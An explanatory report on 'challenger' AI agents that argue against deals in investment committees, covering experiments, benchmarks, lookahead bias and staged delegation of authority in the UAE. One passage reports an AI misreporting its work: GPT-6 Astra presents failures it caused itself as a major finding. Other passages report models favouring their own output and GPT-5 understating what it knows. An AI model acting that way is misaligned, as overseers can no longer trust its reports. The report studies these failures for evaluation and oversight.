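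The strongest result so far comes from Córdova and colleagues, who asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The task was a hidden profile. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each person had two more that the others couldn't see. Some groups had no AI, some had GPT-5 sending messages to the whole group, and the rest had it writing to each member privately. GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

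Without AI, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate. With each of the two AI arrangements, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). The model didn't have the facts about the candidates, so it couldn't have revealed the answer. When it wrote to the whole group, members shared 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate on average, compared with 1.7 without AI.

This is encouraging for the use of AI in meetings, but it is weaker evidence about challenger agents in particular. Nearly everyone received summaries and many received encouragement to speak, so the experiment can't show how much the devil's advocate contributed. The scoring may also have favoured groups with AI, because a group was correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with AI were far more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may have come from winning over a last holdout, which matters less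 on a committee that decides by majority. In an earlier experiment that Córdova and colleagues cite, AI help increased information sharing but didn't reliably improve accuracy.

*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), by a research group in South Korea, studied whether AI can help a junior member disagree with senior ones. In the system it describes, the junior member sends the AI a private message, and the AI rewrites the point and posts it as its own. The AI also posts counterarguments of its own, so that nobody can tell which ones came from a person.

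The full test in 2026 had 96 people in 24 groups. Seniors believed they could decide whether the junior received a bonus, which gave the junior a reason to be careful. Each group worked on one case without AI and another with it. The AI produced its own counterarguments in every group, and in half of them it could also relay the junior's messages, which only the junior knew. The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

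| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process overall | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Relaying juniors' ideas as if they were the AI's did the opposite of what the designers had hoped. Juniors saw seniors dismiss their ideas because they seemed to come from a machine, and one told the researchers that this was intimidating. The AI's own counterarguments worked better, and one junior said, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out". An agent's objection may therefore help a doubtful analyst to speak, even if it persuades nobody. But a fund shouldn't have the agent present an analyst's doubts as its own.

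The cases had no right answer, so these results concern only how participants felt. They also come from just 24 juniors. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had reported that AI counterarguments raised satisfaction in 12 groups, but this is probably not independent confirmation, because the later paper very likely includes the earlier sessions. In both papers, the juniors who faced the counterarguments had an average safety score of 4.08 with a standard deviation of 2.15.

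Córdova and colleagues mention one experiment with professionals, who were developing product ideas at the same company. An "AI teammate" helped individuals perform about as well as teams, but teams with AI didn't do significantly better than teams without it. The result has limited relevance here because the AI was a collaborator rather than a critic. Mubadala's committee can already tell its AI member to argue against a proposal. It could run a much more informative trial by having the AI do this for a random half of its deals.

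### Trusting the agent too much and ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can affect committee members even though they only have to consider the agent's objections, because a long list with page numbers and recalculated returns looks authoritative. Rejecting a deal is also safer for each member than approving it. If the fund buys the company and loses money, somebody may find the agent's warning in the files, but few people will ask about a good company that the fund didn't buy.

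A committee's size may not protect it from an AI agent's mistakes. Chiang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that groups followed an AI model's recommendations more than individuals did, including when the model was wrong. They suggest that some members start from the AI's answer and others then follow those members or avoid a quarrel. The evidence concerns AI that recommends a decision, so it applies only indirectly to an agent that argues against a proposal. The nearest equivalent at a fund would be a member who starts from the agent's return of 7.1% and never asks whether 8 times earnings was a reasonable assumption.

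If the agent reports nothing serious, committee members may also take this as approval and ask fewer questions themselves. But the agent may have found nothing serious only because the seller left a damaging contract out of the files.

Routine dismissal is the opposite failure, and the experiments contain plainer examples of it. One senior in the 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", and another said that words carried less weight when they didn't come from a person. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, the critic sometimes repeated an argument or asked about facts that nobody had. Some participants laughed at it or decided to leave it alone, and one wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own". Stronger models should repeat themselves less, but people who discount a machine on principle won't necessarily take them more seriously. The same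 paper cites research in which human members treated an AI as secondary even though it had the same right to speak and vote as they did.

A committee can give the agent's objections too little weight on one deal and too much on another. Members may dismiss objections to a deal they like as routine, but quote the agent at length against a deal they dislike. The average attention paid to objections might look reasonable even though they had changed nobody's mind.

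A fund could use old or invented proposals to test how well members judge the agent's objections. It would give them one sound objection and one with a clear error, such as a multiple of revenue used in place of a multiple of earnings. Members trust the agent too much if their support for the deal falls equally after both objections, and they are ignoring it if their support doesn't change after either. The test should include deals members like and deals they don't, and members must not know about it in advance, because they would look for the error.

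### When and how to present the objections

A member who has read the agent's objections can no longer give an independent opinion. If everyone reads the same list first, the committee may spend its meeting on those objections and miss one that only a single member knows about. Recording each member's view before they read the list preserves that knowledge. It also makes members think about the deal for themselves first, which resembles the "cognitive forcing" methods that Chiang and colleagues cite as a way to reduce overreliance on AI.

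The argument for showing the objections first is that people defend positions they have already taken. Nemeth's participants already had an opinion when they met the devil's advocate, and they responded by finding more support for it. A member who has told the committee that the deal is excellent will find it hard to say otherwise an hour later.

Members can avoid most of this problem by recording their first view privately. They could write down a probability, such as a 70% chance that the deal will earn at least the hurdle rate, because moving from 70% to 55% is easier than changing a yes to a no. After reading the objections, they would give a second figure, and the committee could compare the two to see whether the agent had changed anyone's mind. The first figures might also reveal that some members already had serious doubts. The research suggests that the committee should hear these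 sincere dissenters before it hears the agent.

Córdova et al. and Chiang et al. both collected individual choices before the discussion, but neither tested a different order. The case for recording views first is therefore only a reasonable inference. At the first screening, where one investor decides quickly, the fund would lose little by attaching the objections to the proposal from the start.

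Written objections are better suited to a deal than to a chat between strangers, because members can check the sources before the meeting and the agent can't change its argument to please whoever is speaking. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth described an investment firm that does its due diligence, chooses a stock, and then spends several days writing pages on why that decision is wrong. The work has to stand up to questioning. She called the method "a clone of authentic dissent". It presumably works partly because people at the firm have to do the thinking, so a fund that has an agent produce the same memo in ten minutes shouldn't expect the same effect.

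A live agent can answer questions and respond to a bad argument when somebody makes it. In the 2024 experiment, participants gave higher ratings to critics that joined the discussion than to those that only asked opening questions. The critics that joined in also seemed to reduce reliance on wrong AI recommendations slightly more, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Across the two targets of criticism, joining in made no significant difference to accuracy.

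Interruptions need good timing. The Korean system spoke after every eight messages, and one junior complained about the wait before a relayed point appeared. Córdova and colleagues had GPT-5 score how useful each kind of message would be, from 0 to 100, and sent one only if the best score was above 70. If somebody wrote in the meantime, their system dropped the message and started again. An investment committee could more simply let the agent speak only when a member asks it something, provided it has already delivered its objections in writing.

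It is also better for the agent to answer in front of everyone. In the hiring experiment, private and public messages led to the same accuracy, but participants preferred public ones on almost every measure, and some disliked knowing that their teammates were getting different messages from the AI. Private conversations would also let a member collect arguments from the agent that nobody else could check.

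None of these experiments required anyone to answer the critic. If the deal team had to reply, it would be harder to ignore an objection without giving a reason. Replies would also help reduce automation bias, because members would see the agent's valid objections alongside its mistakes, such as treating the bankrupt owner's forced sale as a normal one.

The obvious drawback is that objections take work to answer. A team that has to answer thirty will answer them badly, perhaps using another language model, and the committee will learn to skip both the objections and the replies. A fund could ask for replies only to the three objections that would reduce the return most. In each reply, the team would cite new evidence, change the forecast, or accept the risk and explain why the deal is still worth doing. Committee members would read the replies after recording their first view and before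 giving their second, so they could spend the meeting on the points they still disagree about.

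## How to measure whether the objections are right

A fund also needs to know how often its challenger agent is right, because a committee can act on bad objections even when it hears them in the best possible order. A factually correct objection may not matter to the return, and even one that lowers the forecast return can lead the fund to drop a deal that would have made money. The fund therefore has to test separately whether an objection is factually correct, how it affects the return, and whether acting on it leaves the fund better off. The last test takes by far the longest.

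### Checking the facts and the effect on the return

A reviewer who didn't work on the deal can check the facts in days by opening the cited page, confirming the figure and repeating the calculation. Suppose a fund considers 40 proposals a year and its agent raises three objections to each. If the reviewer finds that 80% of the 120 objections are correct, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. It will be somewhat wider in practice, because one misread table can make all three objections to a deal wrong, but the fund will still have a usable figure within a year.

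This check covers only the objections the agent raised. To find out what it misses, the fund can plant errors in old or invented proposals. *The More the Better?* (2026) compares single agents with teams of agents in roughly this way, using financial memos with known defects. The agent passes or fails each memo on each requirement. Its hit rate is the share of real defects it marks as fails, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean items it marks as fails. The researchers also set five predictions before the main comparison, using a pilot on separate memos. The fund should likewise choose its measures in advance, as Sanchez advised, so that it can't later pick whichever one makes the agent look good.

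A high score on planted errors doesn't show that the agent can recognise a bad deal, because a proposal for a terrible company can be free of mistakes.

To test whether a correct objection matters, an analyst changes only the disputed number in the forecast and compares the new return with the hurdle rate, as with the lower sale multiple in the $500 million example. The fund can then record what share of the agent's objections would push a deal below the hurdle. The analyst should do this in the deal team's spreadsheet, because an agent that misread the forecast will probably repeat the mistake when it tests its own objection.

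### What a warning is worth

Whether the objections leave the fund better off depends on what it does with them. The simplest policy is to drop every deal that the agent flags. Compared with buying everything, the average value of this policy per proposal is:

V = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·G

Here p is the share of proposals that are bad deals, h is the hit rate (now the share of bad deals the agent flags), and f is the false alarm rate (the share of good deals it flags). L is the loss on a bad deal and G is the gain on a good one. So p·h·L is the average loss the fund avoids, and (1 − p)·f·G is the average profit it gives up.

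Suppose a fund reviews 100 proposals, of which 20 are bad, using an agent with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 25%. A bad deal loses $40 million and a good one gains $25 million. These figures are invented, since no fund has published its own. The agent flags 14 bad deals and 20 good ones. Dropping all 34 saves 14 × $40 million, or $560 million, and gives up 20 × $25 million, or $500 million, so the fund gains $60 million.

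| What the fund drops | Bad deals dropped | Good deals dropped | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged deal, false alarm rate 25% | 14 | 20 | +$60 million |
| Every flagged deal, false alarm rate 28% | 14 | 22.4 | $0 |
| Every flagged deal, false alarm rate 30% | 14 | 24 | −$40 million |
| Flagged deals that the committee also rejects, false alarm rate 25% | 12.6 | 10 | +$254 million |
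| 34 deals picked at random | 6.8 | 27.2 | −$408 million |

Only 41% of the deals flagged by the agent in the table's top row are bad, but the fund still gains on average by dropping them. Dropping a deal is worthwhile on average if the chance that it is bad exceeds G ÷ (L + G), which is about 38% here. The gain disappears if the false alarm rate rises from 25% to 28%.

The value is just as sensitive to the share of bad deals. If only 10% of the proposals are bad and nothing else changes, the fund loses about $283 million by dropping every flagged deal. It breaks even when about 18% are bad. An agent whose objections are worth following at the first screening, where many proposals are bad, could therefore lose the fund money at the final committee stage, because due diligence has already removed most of the bad proposals.

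In the table, a committee reviews the flags, upholding 90% of the correct ones and overturning half of the false ones, which raises the gain from $60 million to $254 million. Most of an agent's value may therefore come from people's ability to tell its good objections from its bad ones. It is unknown whether a real committee can do this as well, and the experiments with AI critics give little reason to assume it.

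The formula also assumes that the fund would otherwise have bought all 100 companies. If the committee would have rejected five of the 14 bad deals anyway, the agent deserves credit for only nine, and the $60 million gain becomes a $140 million loss (unless the committee would also have rejected some of the good deals). The formula can also understate the agent's value, because it leaves out the benefit of objections that lead to a lower price or other conditions. Finally, L and G are averages, and an agent that catches ten small failures but misses one disaster can have a good hit rate and still be nearly useless.

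### Why the answer takes years

The fund may not know the return on a company it buys in 2026 until 2031. By then it will probably have replaced the model behind its agent several times, so the hit rate it measures for the agent's objections will apply to a model it no longer uses.

There are also very few deals to count. With 40 proposals a year, of which 20% are bad, the fund sees 8 bad deals. If the agent flags about 70% of them, the usual 95% margin of error is:

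1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 8) = 0.32

The measured hit rate is therefore uncertain by about 32 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be 40% or nearly 100%. After five years and 40 bad deals, the margin is still about 14 points, so the range is 56% to 84%. In the 100-proposal example, dropping every flagged deal would lose $52 million at the bottom of that range and gain $172 million at the top. After five years, the fund still couldn't tell whether obeying the agent makes or loses money, even if it knew that the false alarm rate was exactly 25%.

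It wouldn't know that either. Five years would bring 160 good deals and a margin of error of about 7 points on the false alarm rate, but 25% is only 3 points from the break-even rate. These calculations also treat deals as independent, and a recession can ruin several at once, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Rejected deals cause a different problem because they often leave no result. Suppose the committee acts on the flags as well as it does in the table. It drops 12.6 of the 20 bad deals and buys 7.4, of which the agent had flagged 1.4. A fund that looked only at the companies it bought would calculate a hit rate of 19% instead of the true 70%, and a false alarm rate of 14% instead of 25%. The measured hit rate falls further as the committee upholds more of the agent's correct warnings.

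The fund can track some of the deals it dropped to see how they turned out. Another investor may have bought the company, and its later accounts or sale price may be public. This works better for large companies than for small private ones. The company might also have done better or worse under the fund's ownership.

A cleaner method is for the fund to seal the agent's objections and have the committee decide without seeing them. The fund can eventually compare every flag on a deal that goes ahead with the deal's result. This costs money if the agent's objections are good. With the example's figures, sealing the flags on a year's 40 proposals would cost the fund about $24 million compared with dropping every flagged deal, and about $102 million compared with the careful committee. The fund could instead seal a random fraction of the flags and make an exception for signs of fraud, but it would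 learn more slowly.

The fund can also check the agent's objections against early results. If the agent predicts that a company's largest customer will leave in year two, the fund can see in year two whether that happened. One deal can produce several such predictions, so they accumulate much faster than returns do. But a company can lose its largest customer and still beat the hurdle rate, so early results show how well the agent predicts what happens to companies and are only weak evidence of whether its objections make money.

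### Why tests on past deals mislead

The fund can test the agent on old deals without waiting to see how they turn out, but the model's training data may include information about the outcomes. A model learns from text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If that text covers the pandemic, the agent may object to a 2019 proposal to buy a chain of cinemas because people could stop going to the cinema, and this objection would not be good evidence of foresight.

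In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much of this knowledge a model has. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for economic and market figures, giving it only the name of the series and the date. Its monthly figures for US unemployment were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for dates before its October 2023 cutoff and 0.26 points for dates after it. GPT-4o also recalled individual share prices, especially those of prominent companies and from recent years.

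Telling a model to forget what happened after a certain date may not stop it from using that knowledge. The researchers told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether economic growth in a given quarter was above 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters before its real training cutoff. For quarters after the real cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, though there were only about five of them.

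Hiding the company's identity doesn't reliably work either. The researchers removed the names, numbers, places and dates from a speech to investors by the head of Ethan Allen, an American furniture company. GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. It also recognised every investor call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft with these details removed. A mid-sized private company would be harder to identify, but the model could still use what it knows about the industry and the economy in the period.

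Lopez-Lira and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, which is more worrying for a fund. If a model's training data included a deal's outcome, a correct forecast could come from skill or from memory, and the model's answers alone can't show which. A wrong forecast is no more informative, since the model may be imitating what people believed at the time. A model that fails to recall a deal when asked may still have memorized it, because a different question might elicit the memory. Strictly speaking, then, no score on old deals proves anything about forecasting skill. In practice the degree of contamination surely varies, and a test on obscure companies is better than one on famous ones, but a fund has no good way to work out how much better.

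The researchers classify extracting names, dates and reported numbers from old documents as usually safe, because the right answer doesn't depend on what happened later. Identifying risks is unsafe, even if the model is only asked to list every risk mentioned in a 2007 earnings call, because its sense of what counts as a risk reflects the crash of 2008. So a fund can use old proposals to test whether its challenger agent notices contradictions within a proposal, but not whether the agent would have foreseen a failure.

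Newer models have the same problem. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on dated American financial facts, such as inflation in a given month. Lopez-Lira and Tang also worked on the study, so it isn't entirely independent. GPT-5 picked the right answer 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing, but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. It got 61% of the facts it said it didn't know right. When the researchers told it to answer as of a date before the event, it almost stopped claiming any prior knowledge, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. An agent's statement that it doesn't remember a deal is therefore very weak evidence that it doesn't.

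Qian and colleagues also warn against relying on the cutoff date that a supplier publishes. However, they found that GPT-5's knowledge ended when OpenAI said it did, and that the knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.3 faded ten quarters before its stated cutoff. A fund that tested only on deals after the stated date would have been safe with both models, though with Llama it would have excluded some usable deals.

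Even a model with no memory of an outcome can beat chance. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past American economic growth and gave them only a date. Models trained only on text written before that date still scored up to 0.64, where random guessing scores 0.5, apparently because some eras are better than others. A fund could run a similar test by giving its agent only the year and industry of each old deal. If the agent identifies the failures nearly as well as it does with the full proposal, its analysis adds little. Models trained only on text up to a fixed date aren't yet practical for the agent's actual work. Those that Qian and colleagues tried are tiny by current standards and scored close to chance on events both before and after their cutoffs.

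That leaves tests on events that haven't happened yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) has models estimate economic indicators before governments publish them, so the models can't rely on memory. Those answers arrive within weeks, but a fund that did the same with deals would again have to wait years for results. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tries to detect the bias in a set of forecasts instead of removing it. This could show a fund that a good result on old deals is suspect, but it wouldn't produce a trustworthy one.

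Testing an agent on a few recent deals can't rule out that it did well on old ones by remembering how they turned out. An agent might do about equally well on 200 old deals and 10 recent ones even if memory helped it on the old ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a test with so small a sample would usually miss even a large difference.

### How good AI is at financial analysis now

Public benchmarks show what the underlying models can and can't do, but a fund can't use them to predict how its own agent will perform. The best known is probably Finance Agent, from the testing company Vals AI. As of 19 November 2026, the company's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first with 69.5%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon second with 68.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 third with 67.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is well down the list with 60.8%.

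The questions in version 2 of Vals AI's Finance Agent benchmark concern American public companies and are meant to suit a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. According to *Finance Agent v2*, which describes the benchmark as of June 2026, an agent searches company filings and the web, uses a calculator and writes an answer. Graders check the answer against a list of points, and it scores zero if it misses any point marked as a "dealbreaker". Other answers can earn partial credit, so a score of 69.5% doesn't mean that 69.5% of the answers were fully correct. In June, the share of fully correct answers was 11 to 13 percentage points lower than the headline score.

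The best score in June was 57.9%, so models have improved quickly, although the benchmark has also moved from version 2 to version 2.1 since then. The June results by category are more useful to a fund. Models scored above 70% on summarising filings and analysing earnings. No model scored above 23% on financial modelling or on precedents (working out what buyers paid in earlier acquisitions). The objection about sale multiples in the $500 million example depends on both of these skills. Today's models are probably better at both, and an agent that is given the comparable sales has an easier job than one that must find them, but a fund should check these calculations before any others.

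Benchmarks can also be too rigid. In one sample question, a model had to determine whether the health insurer Centene owed its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The model answered that Centene had paid rebates under state rules in both years but owed none when treated as a single company. It lost marks because the graders expected a plain statement that no rebate was due. A committee might well have preferred the longer answer.

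*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fund's work. Its benchmark has 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional about 27 hours on average. In each task, the agent receives a short request and a folder of around 19 files, including contracts, emails, spreadsheets and chat messages that may contradict one another. In one, the investment committee meets that afternoon and the agent must work out what price to put to it. Experts wrote an average of 84 criteria per task, covering the agent's working and judgement as well as its final numbers.

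GPT-6 Astra came first with 57.6%, but the next three models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, were too close to separate statistically. The models usually calculated correctly but often started from the wrong numbers. In a lending task, agents used the wrong earnings figure to work out how much a company could borrow. In another task, they correctly applied the payment rules for a drug royalty to a forecast that left out a sales channel.

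The leading models also found important facts and failed to use them. In one acquisition, the buyer could reduce its offer by $1.25 million by choosing a different closing date. Several of the models' attempts included the buyer's right to choose the date, but none applied the reduction. An agent that did this would pass a fact check and still miss the effect on the return.

The finding most relevant to a challenger agent is that models had difficulty questioning an assumption they had been given unless the request told them to. A challenger agent is told to, so the weakness may be much smaller in practice, but nobody has rerun the benchmark with that instruction. The result suggests that a general assistant that only summarises a proposal will tend to accept the deal team's assumptions.

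| Benchmark | Work tested | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2.1 | Research on public companies | 69.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| DeepFinance | Full private equity and banking assignments | 57.6%, GPT-6 Astra |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting tasks lasting hours | 75.5%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| CorpFin (retired) | Reading long credit agreements | 73.2%, Claude Opus 5 |

The APEX-Agents score comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Vals AI stopped testing new models on *CorpFin* in August 2026 because scores had levelled off, with the top three within two points of each other.

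The rankings disagree so much that a fund shouldn't choose a model from any one of them. GPT-6 Astra leads DeepFinance but is 31st on Finance Agent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on GDPx, which covers finance and ten other fields. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Finance Agent gives every model the same six tools, while Hahn and colleagues ran each model in the software its users would normally have. Price is also a poor guide. On Finance Agent, Inkling 2 Small scores within two points of Claude Fable 5.2 and costs 18 cents a question instead of $4.83, but an earlier small model from the same company came last on DeepFinance.

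Few of these benchmarks report false alarms separately, although the value formula shows how much they matter. *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026) is an exception. It tested 14 agents on 82 cases that required them to recognise news that might move a share price. The researchers invented the news that mattered, so the agents couldn't have read about it, and mixed it with real articles. The best agent got all of its labels right in 52.4% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well on the invented news, but GPT-5.4 raised false alarms on 7% of the real articles and Claude Opus 4.8 on 35%. Rates for news articles won't carry over directly to deals, but if they did, GPT-5.4 would gain the fund $420 million in the 100-proposal example and Claude Opus 4.8 would lose it $140 million, assuming identical hit rates.

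Studies of professional work outside finance help show how good a score of 60% or 70% is. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The researchers consider this a failing score because they would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a colleague had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. A challenger agent could make the same kind of mistake by failing to open a file and reporting that the seller had withheld it.

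The November round tested newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The last problem matters most here, since a committee will read only a few objections.

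The models also ranked their own output above better work by people. This is a serious problem for any fund that plans to let AI judge its agent's objections. An agent that compares its own forecast with the deal team's may favour its own even when the team's is better, and the same bias could lead it to reject a good reply. A grader built on the same model might share that bias. Finance Agent also uses models as graders, but its jury of three comes from different developers, which should reduce the effect of any one model's bias towards its own output. A fund could do the same for routine checks, and have experienced investors grade a random sample of objections and replies without knowing which ones a machine wrote.

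## What the agent may do, and who answers for it

A fund can let its challenger agent comment on a deal only when asked, reject proposals before a person sees them, or do something in between. The public description of the Abu Dhabi system leaves the agent's authority unclear, including whether anyone at the fund must respond to its objections.

### From commenting to acting alone

| Authority | What a mistake can cost | Record the fund needs |
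|---|---|---|
| Comments on request | Reading time, or false reassurance | Each request and answer, and the deals on which nobody asked |
| Comments on every deal | Committee time spent on false objections | The original objections, the documents read and the model version |
| Requires a written reply | Days of the deal team's work | The reply, its evidence and who accepted it |
| Delays a vote | Possibly the deal | The reason for the delay, its length and who ended it |
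| Votes | A wrong decision when people are closely divided | The vote, the reasons and the result without the agent |
| Acts alone | A good company lost or a bad one bought | Every step, with a regular sample for a person to review |

An agent that comments only when asked, as Mubadala's does, causes little direct damage, but the committee can avoid criticism by not asking. A list of the deals on which nobody consulted the agent would show how often this happens.

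If the agent comments on every deal, the committee can't avoid criticism in this way, and the extra work is small. In the earlier example, the agent raises 120 objections a year and 80% are correct, so 24 are wrong. If each error takes two hours to discover, the fund loses 48 hours of work a year. Requiring a written reply takes more time. If each reply takes a day, the deal teams spend 120 working days a year on them, or about half of one employee's time. Half an employee's salary is still small compared with the loss from a single bad acquisition.

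Letting the agent delay a vote is a much bigger step, because the seller may find another buyer in the meantime. In the earlier 100-proposal example, the agent flags 20 good deals and 14 bad ones. Suppose rivals take a fifth of the good deals while the fund waits but only a twentieth of the bad ones, since good companies attract more buyers. The fund then gives up $100 million in profit and avoids $28 million in losses. The delays would have to produce $72 million worth of better decisions to break even. A fund could limit this risk by allowing one short delay per deal and letting the committee's chair end it with a written reason.

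Giving a vote to an agent whose task is to oppose only raises the approval threshold, which the fund could do without any software. On a committee of seven people, four votes approve a deal by simple majority. If the fund adds an agent that always votes no, approval needs five votes out of eight, and all five have to come from people. An agent that votes on the merits can decide the result when the people are closely divided, and those are the deals on which its judgement is hardest to check.

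The most plausible task for an agent acting alone is rejecting weak ideas at the first screening, because buying a company without human approval is much riskier. Even screening alone is hard to justify on present evidence, because a fund would need many years of results to know whether dropping every deal the agent flags makes or loses money.

For now, it is probably best for the agent to comment on every deal and for staff to reply in writing to the few objections that matter most. A fund can learn within a year whether the agent gets its facts right, and a good record on facts is enough to justify asking staff to answer it. Letting the agent delay or reject deals would require evidence about returns, and no fund has published any.

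### The panel's advice

According to Al Bayan, Sanchez said in Sharjah that organisations should give AI systems authority in stages, beginning with low-risk tasks, and that people must be able to review the systems' decisions and trace the reasons for them. She expected critical thinking, judgement and taking responsibility to remain among the most important human roles.

She also said that to turn a prototype built in a few hours into an application it can depend on, an institution has to join up its systems and data, run security tests, set accuracy standards in advance and train its staff in new ways of working. A prototype challenger agent could be little more than a chatbot with a proposal pasted into it. The fund would need joined-up data before the agent could compare that proposal with old ones, and security tests before anyone gave it documents for a live deal. Training is easy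 to neglect, but a committee that doesn't know how the agent fails will have trouble deciding which objections to check.

Semaan, of Microsoft, urged organisations to redesign a few procedures and test them before expanding, with senior management leading the change. Employees would assign tasks to agents, monitor their performance and check the results, and people would remain responsible for final decisions. For a fund, this might mean starting with the first screening in one department instead of changing every committee at once.

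She also called for security controls that would let organisations trace agents' work and, in Al Bayan's wording, hold the agents accountable for results. Tracing the work is practical, but an agent can't literally be held accountable. It has no salary or reputation to lose and can't pay for a loss, so the person who gave it the task or the organisation that supplied the agent must be accountable.

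In their reported remarks, neither speaker gave a test for when an agent has earned more authority. The advice to proceed gradually works best when mistakes are small, frequent and quick to appear, which is much more true of office purchasing than of buying companies.

### One purchase, from request to contract

Inception's procurement software is closer to taking action than a challenger agent is. On 10 February 2026, the Department of Government Enablement (2026), which runs Abu Dhabi's government technology, announced an agreement with Inception to develop and use AI across the emirate's government. The first phase covers procurement and human resources. The procurement part should have about 25 uses of AI, from registering suppliers to analysing contracts. It includes "virtual purchasing assistants" for repetitive orders, tools that help draft requests for proposals, and copilots for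 negotiation.

Suppose a department needs 500 laptops and expects to pay $600,000. The table follows the purchase through the kinds of tools Inception sells. Neither Inception nor the department has published which steps require a person's approval, so the last column shows a reasonable design.

| Step | What the software could do | Where a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Prepare the order and look for an existing contract | The budget holder approves the spending |
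| Request for proposals | Draft the requirements | A procurement officer approves them before publication |
| Supplier registration | Collect and check company documents | An officer reviews any supplier that fails a check |
| Comparison of bids | Score the suppliers | The procurement officer approves the choice |
| Negotiation | Suggest offers and arguments | The officer approves each offer |
| Contract | Compare the draft with the agreed terms | An authorised official signs |

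If the department were replacing 20 keyboards under an existing contract, the purchasing assistant could safely place the order itself, because a mistake would mean returning some keyboards. But if the assistant can spend $10,000 per order without approval, it could buy all the laptops through 60 such orders. The department would also need to limit the total that the assistant can spend with one supplier over a month or a year.

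Procurement is also a better place to learn whether an agent deserves more authority. A large government places many similar orders and can see within weeks whether the goods arrived at the agreed price. An investment committee has far fewer results, and they take years to arrive. A good record in procurement is therefore evidence that Inception can build dependable software, but it is little evidence that its agent can recognise a bad deal.

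The record in procurement is itself thin. According to Middle East AI News' *First commercial product from G42's Inception announced*, G42, the first user of Inception's procurement product, reported 40% shorter sourcing and contract cycles, cost savings of 7–10% and contract compliance above 90%. Savings at that rate would be $42,000 to $60,000 on the $600,000 laptop order, but G42 didn't explain what it was comparing prices with. It is much easier to save money against a supplier's opening offer than against last year's price.

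The same article says that average turnaround fell from three months to ten days and presents this as the 40% improvement. But a fall from about 90 days to 10 is an 89% cut, and a 40% cut would leave 54 days. Perhaps the ten days refer to simpler purchases and the 40% to all purchases. A buyer should ask for the underlying numbers and bear in mind that the customer reporting these results owns the supplier.

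Another Inception product used at G42, Nomad, is closer to a challenger agent. *GenAI@Work* (2025), the business school INSEAD's account of an October 2025 panel in Abu Dhabi, describes how one model in Nomad generates hypotheses and another challenges them. G42 had applied it to more than 100,000 of its contracts and found hidden risks, though the account doesn't give the number of risks or false alarms. Inception had this software a year before the Sharjah panel, so it may be a forerunner of the fund's system.

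Inception's Sanchez also spoke on that panel, beside Aidan Millar, Mubadala's head of AI enablement. Mubadala was then developing digital twins of experts, including a lawyer, a tax specialist and a chief financial officer, to challenge assumptions at its investment committee. Its plans were very similar to Inception's, but INSEAD presents the two projects separately and doesn't report that Inception built Mubadala's twins.

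### Agents in half of federal government operations

The UAE's federal government wants to move much faster than the Sharjah speakers' advice suggests. In April 2026 the Cabinet announced a plan to use AI agents in half of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". He said the government would assess ministers and agency heads partly on how quickly they adopted the technology.

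The UAE government launched its first four agents in May, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services*. In June, 50 federal bodies were given 90 days to develop their own agents. Some government bodies have set themselves a higher target, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

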